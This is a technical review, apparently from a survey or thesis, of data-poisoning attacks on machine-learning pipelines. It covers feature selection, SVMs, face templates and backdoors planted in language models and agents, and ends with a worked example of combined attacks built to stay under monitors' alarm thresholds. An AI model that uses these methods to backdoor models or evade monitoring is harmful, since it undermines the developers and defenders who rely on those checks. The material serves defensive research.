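Xiao and colleagues suggest that ridge was more robust because it keeps more features and spreads weight more evenly among them, so each training file has less effect on the selection. In the one-feature example, the seven added files raised the feature's weight under ridge only from 0.073 to 0.092, while LASSO went from dropping the feature to selecting it.

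Statisticians value LASSO's penalty for making models robust to random noise, but it does not protect them from deliberate attacks. By using fewer features, LASSO varies less from one sample to the next but has a larger systematic error, or bias. Random errors in different files tend to cancel out, but an attacker's files all shift the model in the same direction, so they add to the bias. A method that relies on a few features is easier to shift in this way.

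The comparison also depends on how the defender sets λ. In the 2015 experiment, λ stayed the same however much poison the attacker added. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) called this "overly pessimistic" in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*. They gave the defender a small set of trusted examples and let her choose the λ that worked best on them. The attacker knew these examples and took them into account but could not change them.

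They tested this with logistic regression, another linear classifier, on three pairs of image categories, such as the digits 0 and 8. They used 5,000 training images and 500 or 1,000 trusted ones. The best λ rose and then levelled off as the attacker added poison. Test error increased only moderately, even when the poison reached 35% of the training data. The LASSO and ridge penalties gave similar protection. A large λ fixed in advance also limited the damage, but made the classifier less accurate when there was no attack.

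This defence needs examples that the attacker cannot tamper with. Ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the training data into a part for fitting and a part for checking, would not be enough, because both parts would contain poisoned examples.

The researchers also calculated Kuncheva's index, which fell as the poison increased in every test. The attacker had aimed only to raise the classifier's error, so the change in the selected features was a side effect. A defender who sees changes in both the selected features and the error therefore can't conclude that someone planned a combined attack.

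### Attackers who cannot see the data

In the PDF experiment, hiding the training files from the attacker gave almost no protection. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) proved that hiding the training data can make a big difference in other cases. A data-aware attacker sees the actual training sample before choosing her poison. A data-oblivious attacker knows the selection method and the distribution the sample will come from, but not the sample itself. Either attacker wins if her poison changes the set of features that LASSO selects.

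Their theorem shows that, for any number of poisoning points and any two success rates, such as 1% and 99%, there is a feature selection problem in which no data-oblivious attacker succeeds more often than the lower rate, but some data-aware attacker succeeds at least as often as the higher one. Without an attack, LASSO finds the correct features in this problem with high probability.

The proof relies on "unstable" features, which are irrelevant features that happen to match the outcome so well in a particular sample that a few extra points will get them selected. Any given feature is unlikely to be unstable, but with enough features, at least one almost certainly will be. The data-aware attacker looks through the sample and finds it. The data-oblivious attacker can't tell the irrelevant features apart, and she can't promote all of them at once because the size of her points is limited,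 so she has to guess which one is unstable.

Deng and colleagues also ran the attack on a random sample with 300 rows and 500,000 features. Each poisoning point had a 1 for the targeted feature, zeros for all others and an outcome of 1. An attacker who picked her target blindly needed many more points than one who knew the whole sample. The pattern was similar in two medical datasets, one with 187 smokers and 19,993 genes and the other with 171 patients and 5,748 genes. In these datasets, even an attacker who saw half the data could not find the most unstable feature. On images of handwritten digits, the attacker benefited from seeing a smaller share of the data.

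The two studies probably disagree because their data and their attackers' goals differ. The medical datasets have far more features than samples, so their weak spots arise by chance from the particular sample. The PDF data had 114 features and 300 training files, and the attacker wanted to cause errors in general. She could learn much the same relationship between keywords and malware from another 300 files from the same source. The older Malheur collection is closer to the PDF case because it has far more samples than positions, so keeping similar data secret would probably give a company little protection.

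### Changing only a few features

All of these experiments tested availability attacks or attempts to change the selection in any way. Xiao and colleagues also describe, but do not test, an integrity attack, in which the attacker changes the selected set only slightly to make later evasion easier. A spammer might stop the filter from selecting words that she uses often, or promote features that she can easily fake in her real messages.

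An attacker may need to add only a few files. Suppose an event reveals the attacker's new trojan and matches the label in 168 of 300 files. The average product of event and label is 36/300, or 0.12, so LASSO with λ at 0.1 selects the event as a feature. Adding six files in which the event does not match the label reduces the average to 30/306, or 0.098, and LASSO drops the feature. If another feature takes its place in a list of 30 out of 114, Kuncheva's index is still 0.95. A defender who expects some normal variation has little reason to investigate, even though the missing feature may be the one needed to detect the trojan.

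This example is simplified, because real features are correlated and an attacker may not control how her files are labeled. In the malware pipeline, an attacker who wants a file labeled harmless has to get it into a harmless group or make it look harmless to the analyst.

An attacker can also plan to avoid detection. Most earlier attacks on regression aimed only for the greatest damage, according to Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), who added the risk of detection to the attacker's objective in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*. Such an attacker does less damage per point but makes up for it by using more points, each of which looks less unusual. Existing defences failed to stop these attacks, even though the attacks were not designed for any particular defence, and sometimes a defence made the model worse than having none. The study measured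 prediction error, not feature choice, but an attacker targeting feature selection could also aim for both damage and a low risk of detection.

### Choosing features with an attacker in mind

A defender can also select features by how hard they make the system to attack. Zhang and colleagues' method chooses the set *F* of a given size that maximises

$$G(F) + \alpha\,S(F)$$

Here *G* is the classifier's accuracy without an attack, and *S* is the average number of changes that a malicious sample needs before it evades the classifier. The designer sets α to decide how much security counts. The method either adds features one at a time or starts with all of them and removes one at a time. At each step it trains a classifier for every candidate set and simulates evasion attacks on it.

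Zhang and colleagues tested this on spam, choosing from 500 words. Without an attack, the method was about as accurate as ordinary selection. When the attacker altered up to 20 words per message, the method always caught significantly more spam than ordinary selection did. But an attacker who knew the selected words could still evade the filter almost every time by changing up to 20 of them, even if she had to plan the changes on a substitute classifier.

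The results on PDF files were less clear. The method usually did better than ordinary selection, but few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker had perfect knowledge, and more were when she had limited knowledge. The method mostly chose keywords that are more common in malicious files. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, so she could not imitate the low counts of a harmless file.

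Simulating so many attacks takes a lot of computing, so the researchers looked for a substitute that needed less. Earlier work had suggested measuring how evenly a classifier spreads its weights, but across 200 linear classifiers, this had almost no correlation with how hard they were to evade. The result is a reason not to treat even weights as a general sign of security, though it doesn't contradict the explanation above of ridge's advantage against poisoning.

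The method defends only against evasion. It assumes clean training data, and an attacker who poisons the data could distort the estimates of both *G* and *S*. It therefore offers no protection against the 2015 attack.

Standard ways of reducing the number of features give mixed results against attacks. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, tested four of them with five classifiers on a malware dataset with 16 classes and more than 260 features. They flipped training labels, planted a backdoor, or added the same number to all the test data. Two methods helped most consistently, though neither helped in every case. One ranks features by how much accuracy falls when their values are shuffled, and the other by how much information each feature gives about the class. The other two methods often made the damage worse when the attacker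 altered the test data.

Their score compares how far performance falls under attack with and without feature reduction. If a detector dropped from 90% to 70% without feature reduction and from 60% to 50% with it, the score would be positive, even though the reduced version is worse both before and after the attack. The attacks also did not target the selection step, so the results are little evidence of how well these methods would withstand an attacker who does.

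Selecting training examples, rather than features, can even concentrate the poison. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (2026) examined methods that pick the most useful examples for teaching a language model to follow instructions. In one test, selection multiplied the share of poisoned examples by 7 when they made up 10% of the pool, and by almost 13 when they made up only 0.5%, so the smaller attack gained more relative to its size. However, more poison in the selected data did not always make the model worse, as one selection method did no additional harm on any of three measures of truthfulness.

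## Attacks on classifier training

The last learning step in the malware pipeline fits a classifier to the shortened vectors and their labels. An attacker who poisons this step can move the boundary between malicious and harmless files without changing the groups or the selected features.

### Poisoning as a bilevel problem

Suppose a detector measures one number for each file. It averages the numbers for the harmless training files and for the malicious ones, and assigns each new file to the class with the closer average. The harmless files are at 0, 1 and 2 and the malicious ones at 5, 6 and 7, so the averages are 1 and 6 and the boundary is at 3.5. An attacker adds two files at 10 to the training data with the label "harmless". The harmless average rises to 4.6, the boundary moves to 5.3, and the detector misses the malicious file at 5.

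The detector still fits its training data as well as it can. The attacker has chosen data for which the best fit works badly on clean files. This makes poisoning a bilevel problem, with the learner's optimisation nested inside the attacker's, as in the attack on feature selection:

$$\max_{D_p} \; L(D_{\text{val}}, \theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p, \theta)$$

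On the right, the learner looks for the parameters θ that minimize the training loss on the clean data *D*<sub>tr</sub> and the attacker's points *D*<sub>p</sub>. On the left, the attacker chooses *D*<sub>p</sub>, within her budget, so that the resulting parameters θ\* have the largest loss on a clean set *D*<sub>val</sub>. This set excludes her own points because she gains nothing when the detector misjudges files she made up. For an integrity attack, she would replace *L* with a loss on the few cases she cares about.

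To judge a set of points, the attacker has to work out how the learner will respond to it, and the damage may not grow steadily as the attacker adds points. In the example, one file at 10 causes no errors on the six clean files, and two or three cause one error. A fourth raises the harmless average above the malicious one, and the detector then misclassifies four of the six.

### One point against a support vector machine

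In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) solved this problem approximately for the support vector machine (SVM), the type of classifier in the PDF experiment on evasion. An SVM is trained to put every training point on the correct side of the boundary and some distance from it. Its hinge loss for a point with label *y* (+1 or −1) and score *f*(*x*) is max(0, 1 − *y f*(*x*)). A malicious file (*y* = +1) that scores 2 has a loss of 0, one that scores 0.4 has a loss of 0.6, and one that scores −1 has a loss of 2.

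Training gives each point a weight α between 0 and a limit *C* that the designer sets. Points well within their own side of the boundary get a weight of 0, and removing them would not change the classifier. Points exactly on the margin usually get a weight somewhere in between, and points that violate the margin get the full *C*.

The attacker fixes the label of her point and then looks for the position *x*<sub>c</sub> that solves

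$$\max_{x_c} \; \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\big)$$

where the sum covers *m* clean validation points and *f*<sub>x<sub>c</sub></sub> is the SVM trained with her point included. She follows the gradient, which she gets from the optimality conditions, as in the later attack on LASSO.

The gradient contains her point's own weight as a factor, so a point with zero weight gives her no direction to follow. She therefore starts with a copy of a real example and reverses its label, which usually puts it on the wrong side of the boundary. She moves the copy a small step, updates the SVM, recalculates the gradient, and repeats until the loss hardly rises. The steps have to be small because the calculation fails when a training point moves between the three kinds of weight. The method also works for SVMs with curved boundaries, and she can still design her point using the original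 features.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0), with 100 training images and 500 validation images. In the runs they show, a single attack image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack starts by reversing the label of a random image, which did much less damage on its own. As the attack progressed, the image began to resemble the digit its label named. For example, the bottom of the 7 straightened to look like a 1, and the lower part of the 9 became rounder, like an 8. Adding more attack images increased the error steadily, although the results varied a lot between random samples of the data.

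One image was about 1% of this small training set. Anyone who tested the classifier on clean images would notice the error, so the attack is not slight in the sense of the 2013 conjecture. The attacker also knew the training set, although Biggio and colleagues point out that she could use similar data of her own instead.

The attacker also has to control the labels, which is a more serious limit. A spammer can send any message, but the recipients decide whether to mark it as spam. The attack point would have to mislead the recipients as well, and Biggio and colleagues left that problem open. In the malware pipeline, a merged cluster might supply the wrong labels the attacker needs.

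Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues, in *Fishy Faces* (2018), later attacked an SVM inside a face-authentication system. A deep neural network called FaceNet turned each photo into a list of numbers, which the SVM then classified. Adding one crafted image to the SVM's training data could make the system unreliable.

### Replacing a face in small steps

Poisoning can also happen gradually, as with the face template that Roli and colleagues attacked, the average of a person's five latest accepted images. The system's similarity score is

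$$s(x, x_c) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert x - x_c \rVert}$$

for a picture *x* and a stored template *x*<sub>c</sub>. An update threshold of θ therefore accepts any picture within a distance *d* = 1/θ − 1 of the template. The attacker's best picture lies in the direction of her own face, at exactly that distance.

Suppose faces are points on a line, with the victim's five images at 0 and the attacker's face at 3. The system updates the template with any picture within a distance of 1 from it and admits anyone within a distance of 2. The attacker submits pictures that are each exactly 1 from the current template. The first, at 1, moves the average to 0.2, and the second, at 1.2, moves it to 0.44. After four pictures the template is at 1.07, close enough to her real face for the system to admit her. The victim can still get in until the seventh picture, which moves the template to 2.10.

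Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) measured this in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* on 40 people with 60 webcam images each, using templates made from ten images. They tried all 1,560 pairs of attacker and victim. The false acceptance rate is the chance that the system accepts the attacker's own face as the victim's, and the genuine acceptance rate is the chance that it accepts the victim.

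| Fake pictures submitted | False acceptance | Genuine acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1% for most victims | below 50% for several people |
| 5 | 10 to 20% | almost unchanged |
| 10 | near 50% for most victims | much lower for most victims |

The genuine acceptance rate was low for some people from the start because lighting and facial expressions varied so much. An attacker usually needed 10 to 20 pictures to replace the template completely. If she stopped after five, she had at least ten times her original chance of getting in, and the victim would have little reason to complain. When templates were made from five images, half as many pictures led to almost the same rates.

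In these tests, each update discarded a copy of the current average instead of the oldest image, so every fake picture moved the template by *d*/*n*, where *n* is the number of images in the average. If the two faces are a distance *D* apart, the attacker needs about *nD*/*d* pictures. If the system never discards anything, each new picture counts for less, and the attacker needs about *n*(*e*<sup>*D*/*d*</sup> − 1). With ten images and a distance of 3*d*, that is 191 pictures instead of 30. (The published formulas have θ where *d* should be, which would make a stricter threshold easier to attack.) But a system that never discards anything also adapts more slowly as its users age.

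The experiment assumed that only the attacker's pictures updated the template during the attack. This may matter less than it seems, because the update threshold was so strict that most people's templates never changed in normal use. The attacker also knew the victim's template and both thresholds. Roli and colleagues showed that an attacker without this knowledge could start from a similar picture, perhaps from a social network, but needed more submissions. In *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates*, Biggio, Didaci and colleagues (2013) found that the attack also worked against systems that stored several templates per person and against systems that compared faces in other ways.

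The face attack spreads a disturbance over time, and its small steps are bound to add up because they all move the template's average in the same direction. A combined attack spreads the disturbance over several components. The resulting changes, such as a merged cluster, a missing feature and a shifted boundary, differ in kind, so they might add up, not interact or even cancel out.

### A nearly constant number of poisoned documents

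Researchers usually state a poisoning budget as a percentage of the training data. This makes sense for the methods described so far. In the ridge regression example, the influence of one attack file was inversely proportional to the number of training files, so with ten times as much data, an attacker would need roughly ten times as many attack files.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that some attacks on large language models do not follow this rule. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random positions. They also trained the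 two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

The attack was a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers call this a denial-of-service attack, but it resembles an integrity attack because the model works normally without the trigger.

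They measured success by how much the trigger increased perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 meant visibly worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training, while 100 documents were not enough to backdoor any of them. The backdoor appeared after a model had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text it had trained on in between.

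The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An earlier study of pretraining had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1%. At the same average document length, 0.1% is about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest, roughly 600 times as many as this attack needed. A larger training set gives the attacker more places to put the same 250 documents, so a developer who thinks in percentages would be wrong to conclude that it makes the attack harder.

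Souly and colleagues found similar results in the study's other experiments. When they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, the success of a backdoor that switched its output from English to German depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. The same was true when they fine-tuned finished models, that is, trained them further on a smaller dataset. GPT-3.5-turbo learned the German backdoor with a success rate above 80% after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. A formula they fitted to these results implies that a hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about five, although they warn that other formulas could fit as well.

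The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on how the developer trains the model. In one test, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value. The learning rate sets how much the model changes at each training step. The attack also needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same step. The researchers suspect that the model has to learn from poisoned examples in a certain number of separate steps.

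They suggest that diluting the poison with clean data can protect large models less than expected, because these models learn more from each example. The type of attack probably matters too. The SVM attacker wants to change decisions on ordinary images, so every clean image works against her. The backdoor's trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so training on clean documents does little to weaken the backdoor. If this is right, the constant number applies to backdoors and other narrow goals, and percentages may remain the better guide for attacks that aim to cause errors everywhere.

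### Tests and limits of the constant number

It is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, said in its summary that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The backdoors were also fragile in some tests. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model to answer German questions in English, the success rate of its German backdoor fell almost to zero.

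*SilentCall* (2026) tested the rule on a more complex behaviour, using backdoors that cause an AI agent (a model that can operate other software) to make hidden tool calls. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. But the threshold was much higher. No backdoor reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The clean data ranged only from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this is a much narrower test of dilution than the one in 2025.

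The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. The clean examples taught the model to behave normally without the trigger, and when poisoned examples outnumbered them, the backdoor became easy to find. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to plant the backdoor, but not so many that it is easily detected.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. They poisoned only the pretraining text, which totalled 100 billion tokens, and then trained the models on clean data in three further rounds. The largest model had 4 billion parameters. With 0.1% of that text poisoned, it produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, and for 10.5% when the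 trigger was a rare string of symbols.

With the rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the gibberish attack, a single model ran the command for 1.4% of prompts, so 250 documents cannot be a general threshold. The study did not test whether the number of documents needed stays constant, because all the models were trained on the same amount of text, but larger models were more vulnerable to the same poison. The wording also mattered, as documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose produced the 92.7% rate, while the same share of poison written as sample conversations produced 3.2%.

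The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never produced the command without the trigger. An attack on training alone can therefore do serious harm while leaving the usual measures of that component nearly unchanged. This makes the 2013 conjecture harder to support, since a combined attack would have to be even harder to detect or achieve something a backdoor cannot.

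*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found a case in which neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples reliably predicts whether the attack works. Its backdoor made a model with 8 billion parameters answer in German when the prompt began with the user name Michael. In a training set of 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers rose to 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, then fell to 0% when all were. Twenty times as many poisoned examples, without any clean ones, produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time. A developer who tests suspicious data by itself could therefore conclude that it is harmless. For such attacks, a budget has to specify the clean data as well as the poisoned data.

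An attacker also has to write more poisoned documents than end up in the training set, because developers collect only part of the web and filter out much of what they collect, including some of the poisoned data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching a training set. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to post comments on about 190,000 pages. The researchers consider this feasible with automated commenting.

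## How small disturbances combine along the pipeline

Each attack described so far targeted one component. An attacker who targets several has to plan for the whole pipeline, because the same file can affect more than one stage. A file that joins two clusters later becomes a training example for the classifier, and a file meant to mislead feature selection is first assigned to a cluster, which determines its label.

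### The pipeline as one function

Let *D* be the company's own files and *P* the files the attacker adds, so that the system learns from *T* = *D* ∪ *P*. The pipeline calculates

$$C = f(T) \qquad \ell = a(T, C) \qquad S = h(T, \ell) \qquad \theta = t(T, \ell, S)$$

Here clustering (*f*) produces the clusters *C*, the analyst's labelling (*a*) produces the labels ℓ, feature selection (*h*) produces the selected features *S*, and training (*t*) produces the classifier's parameters θ. The attacker's files enter every step directly and also affect the later steps indirectly, through any clusters, labels or features they have already changed.

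If we substitute each step into the next, θ depends only on *T*. The attacker cannot change *D*, so she controls θ through *P* alone, and we can write it as θ(*P*). A combined attack is then the solution of

$$\max_{P \in \Omega} \; L\big(\theta(P), V\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |P| \le m \quad \text{and} \quad M_i(P) \le \tau_i \text{ for every component } i$$

Here *L* is the end-to-end damage, measured on a set *V* of clean files with correct labels. For an integrity attack, *V* contains only the cases the attacker cares about. Ω contains the sets of files she can produce, and *m* is the largest number she can submit. *M*<sub>i</sub> is the statistic that a component monitor tracks, such as the change in the number of clusters, and τ<sub>i</sub> is its alarm threshold.

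The first two claims of the 2013 conjecture hold for a given pipeline if this maximum stays large when the limits τ<sub>i</sub> are tight. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh (2018) used constraints of this kind to get poisoned points past anomaly checks, and found that attacks designed without these constraints were ineffective against the same checks.

The joint problem is hard to solve with the gradient methods that worked against LASSO and the SVM. Moving a file slightly usually leaves the clusters unchanged, so the gradient through the clustering step is zero. When the file crosses a boundary, the clusters change all at once. Biggio and colleagues found the same "really abrupt variations" with clustering alone, which is why Bridge (Soft) uses a smoothed estimate.

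Another solution is to treat the whole pipeline as a black box, as *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does. Its system, SAVAGE, looks for realistic errors in the training data, such as missing values or wrong labels, that do the most damage to the final model. The user caps the expected number of corrupted rows. SAVAGE starts with simple patterns that determine which rows to corrupt, for example by age or type of work. For each pattern, it tunes details such as the age range and the probability of an error. To test each setting, it corrupts the data, reruns the pipeline and measures the result on test data. It then keeps the most harmful patterns, adds another condition to each, and repeats until the damage stops growing.

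In one test on census data, the pipeline repaired missing values automatically and then trained a logistic regression. The researchers measured the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. When they corrupted 10% of the rows at random, the worst of 100 attempts left the AUC at 0.85. Two gradient-based poisoning attacks lowered it to 0.83 and 0.79, and SAVAGE lowered it to 0.58.

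SAVAGE solves only part of the joint problem. It has an end-to-end objective and a budget, but it does not limit how much each component may change, because it is meant to test pipelines against plausible errors, not to hide an attack. It also considers only one type of error in one column at a time to keep the search manageable.

### Why small losses stay small

Suppose a pipeline has three components and catches a malicious file only if all three handle it correctly. If each component handles 95% of malicious files correctly and the failures are independent, the pipeline catches 0.95³, or about 86%, of them. The loss of about 14% is slightly less than the sum of the three individual losses, because some files fail at more than one component. The loss would be only 5% if the same files failed at all three components, and it would reach its maximum of 15%, the sum of the three losses, if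 no file failed more than once.

Small losses at each component are an ineffective way to disable a system. To halve the detection rate, each of three components would have to lose about 21% of the files, which is a large loss. With losses of 5%, it would take 14 components.

Small disturbances cause severe damage only through amplification, where a small change in one component's output causes a much larger change further along the pipeline. The opposite is damping, where a later component reduces or removes an earlier disturbance.

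### Merges, majorities and cut-offs

Small disturbances are most likely to be amplified where a component turns a continuous quantity into a yes-or-no decision. Single-linkage clustering does this when it compares a distance with its cut-off. A bridging point that is barely close enough to two groups merges them completely, however large they are.

Labelling can enlarge the effect of adding a few files to a cluster, but only if the cluster is nearly evenly split between malicious and harmless files. Suppose the analyst gives each cluster the label that fits most of its files. A cluster with 41 malicious and 40 harmless files counts as malicious. If an attacker adds two harmless files, the whole cluster counts as harmless, including the 41 malicious files. The same addition would not change the label of a cluster with 80 malicious files and one harmless file.

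Feature selection has a similar cut-off. The seven files added in the earlier LASSO example moved a feature just past it. LASSO selected the feature but gave it a weight of only 0.001, so a detector that used LASSO's weights would hardly have changed. In the malware pipeline, however, the disturbance is amplified because feature selection passes on only a list of features, without their weights. A linear classifier that fits this feature again by least squares, without a penalty, gives it a weight of 0.101, about a hundred times LASSO's weight.

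Zhu and colleagues observed something similar in methods that fill in missing values. Filling gaps with the median did worse than filling them with the mean in all their experiments, although statisticians usually consider the median more robust to extreme values. They attribute this to the many features that have only two values. For example, if a column contains 510 ones and 490 zeros and an attacker deletes 19 of the ones, the median of the remaining values is still 1 and every gap gets the correct value, but if she deletes 21, the median becomes 0 and every gap gets the wrong one. The mean is about 0.5 in both cases.

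A component can also amplify an attack by learning from poisoned data and then failing to protect the next component. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) examined a pipeline in which a filter removes outliers before a classifier trains on the remaining data. On images of the digits 1 and 7, the paper calculated an approximate upper bound of 7% on the test error for a filter that did not depend on the poisoned data. When the filter was fitted to data with 30% poison, an attack raised the error to 40%, because the poison changed which points counted as outliers and so let harmful points through to the classifier. Poisoning 30% of the data is not a small disturbance, but the result shows that a defence can become much less effective when it learns from the same data as the model it protects.

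### What smooth components guarantee

A component is smooth if a small change in its input can cause only a proportionally small change in its output. Its sensitivity, *K*, is the largest possible ratio between the two changes. If three smooth components form a simple chain, their sensitivities multiply:

$$\lVert \Delta_{\text{out}} \rVert \le K_1 K_2 K_3 \, \lVert \Delta_{\text{in}} \rVert$$

If three successive steps have sensitivities of 2, 1.5 and 0.5, an input change of size 0.01 changes the final output by at most 0.01 × 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.015. In the malware pipeline, the attacker's files also enter the later steps directly, so the bound would be a sum of such products, one for each route from the files to the output.

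Smooth components can still amplify a disturbance. Three in sequence, each with a sensitivity of 10, can amplify it by a factor of up to 1,000. But the bound on the change in output shrinks in proportion to the disturbance, and a defender who knows the sensitivities can calculate it in advance. A cut-off has no finite sensitivity, because an arbitrarily small change can flip the result when the input is close enough to the threshold.

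Changing one training example can affect LASSO much more than ridge regression. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) compared the two by uniform stability, which limits how much the loss on any case can change when one training example changes. For regression with ridge's squared penalty, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of training examples. For LASSO, the paper proved that no useful limit exists. If two features are identical in all the training files, LASSO can put the whole weight on either one, and a single new file in which they differ can decide which. Ridge splits the weight between them. The proof concerns the worst case, and LASSO's selection may be quite stable on a particular dataset.

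*Stability Enhanced Privacy and Applications in Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) used a bound for the elastic net that shrinks as the number of training examples, the overall strength of the penalty or the weight on its squared part increases. But the bound grows without limit as the squared part disappears and only LASSO's penalty is left.

If the designer uses a smooth method's weights to decide which features to keep, a small change in the data can again change the result abruptly. One remedy is to add random noise to the weights before dropping those below a threshold, as the same paper did to protect privacy. Changing one training example then only slightly alters the probability of keeping each feature, whereas without noise it might reverse the decision. *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (2020) used a related method to make statistical conclusions valid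 after feature selection. It randomised each optimisation step of LASSO, bounded the stability of every step and combined the bounds. The combined bound also applies to anything calculated from the result, including the list of selected features. The noise makes the solution somewhat less accurate, and guarantees of this kind generally weaken as the attacker controls more examples.

A defender can also measure how close a selection is to changing. *Learning Sparse Support under Differential Privacy* (2026) scores the stability of LASSO's selection based on its smallest margin to any of several conditions. The conditions include buffers, so replacing one observation changes the score by at most 1. Without the buffers, a single replacement could push a condition past its threshold and drop the score straight to zero. In a malware pipeline, a low score would mean that a few files might be enough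 to change the company's selected features.

### An invented example with 4,000 files

In an invented example, a company has 4,000 files in 40 clusters. One malicious family has 80 files, split between two clusters of 40 files each. All 80 have a feature *f*, which no other file has.

The analyst labels each cluster by the majority of its files. Feature selection keeps *f* if at least 40% of the files with it are labeled "malicious". If *f* is kept, the classifier flags every file that has it. The classifier has no other way to detect the family. Before any attack, all 80 files with *f* are labeled "malicious", so the company keeps *f* and detects the family.

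An attacker can disturb clustering by adding one bridge file without *f*. The file merges one of the malicious clusters into a benign cluster of 150 files, and the majority rule labels the merged cluster benign. Only 40 of the 80 files that contain *f*, or 50%, are then labeled malicious, so the company keeps *f*.

Alternatively, she can disturb feature selection by adding 24 harmless files that carry *f*. They join an existing benign cluster and receive its label. Then 80 of the 104 files carrying *f* (77%) are labelled malicious, and the company again keeps *f*.

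If she does both, only 40 of 104 carriers (38%) are labeled "malicious", so the company drops *f* and no longer detects the family.

| Attack | Files added | Clusters | Carriers labelled malicious | *f* kept? | Family detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 80 of 80 (100%) | Yes | Yes |
| Bridge only | 1 | 39 | 40 of 80 (50%) | Yes | Yes |
| Added carriers only | 24 | 40 | 80 of 104 (77%) | Yes | Yes |
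| Both | 25 | 39 | 40 of 104 (38%) | No | No |

Each part alone does no end-to-end damage, so all the damage of the combined attack is an interaction effect. The family is only 2% of the original data, so the overall error rises by about two percentage points. The rise looks even smaller if the company tests the classifier against its own labels, because half of the family is now labeled "harmless" and the test counts only the other half as missed.

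The attacker could also have reached her goal through one component. If a merger relabels *r* carriers and she adds *x* harmless ones, the company drops *f* when

$$\frac{80 - r}{80 + x} < 0.4 \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad x > 120 - 2.5\,r$$

Without a merger, the attacker needs 121 added carriers. One merger relabels 40 files and reduces this to 21, so her 24 are three more than she needs. If she can merge both malicious clusters into benign ones, she needs no added carriers, and two bridge files would be enough, compared with 25 files in the combined attack.

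The combined attack makes sense only because of the limits in the joint problem. Suppose that one monitor raises an alarm when the number of clusters changes by more than one, and another when more than 30 new files share a previously rare feature. Two bridges would trigger the first alarm and 121 carriers would trigger the second, but one bridge and 24 carriers trigger neither. This combination requires more files than the attack with two bridges.

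A real classifier would probably give *f* less weight after the bridge alone. The single attacks would then do some damage too, and the interaction effect would be smaller. The example also deliberately puts the family close to a cut-off. It proves that slight disturbances can combine into a complete failure for one family, but not that real pipelines are often this close to a cut-off.

None of the attacker's 25 files belongs to the family she wants to protect. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in real census data when they tried to damage a model's performance on 20 randomly chosen subgroups. They compared SAVAGE with an earlier attack that always puts wrong labels inside the targeted group. With the same number of wrong labels, SAVAGE reduced the group's AUC by more than twice as much in over 90% of cases, mainly because it could also put wrong labels in other groups. A defender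 who checks only the affected cases for tampering may therefore miss it.

### What can stop the attack from working

In the example, the two kinds of attack file do not interfere with each other, but real ones might. The 24 carriers have to share *f* with the malicious family and still resemble harmless files closely enough to join a benign cluster. If they join the remaining malicious cluster instead, they get the label "malicious" and the share rises to 64 of 104, or 62%, which makes *f* look more useful than the attacker wants. They might also form their own cluster, as the random points did in the clustering experiments, and the analyst would then examine them separately.

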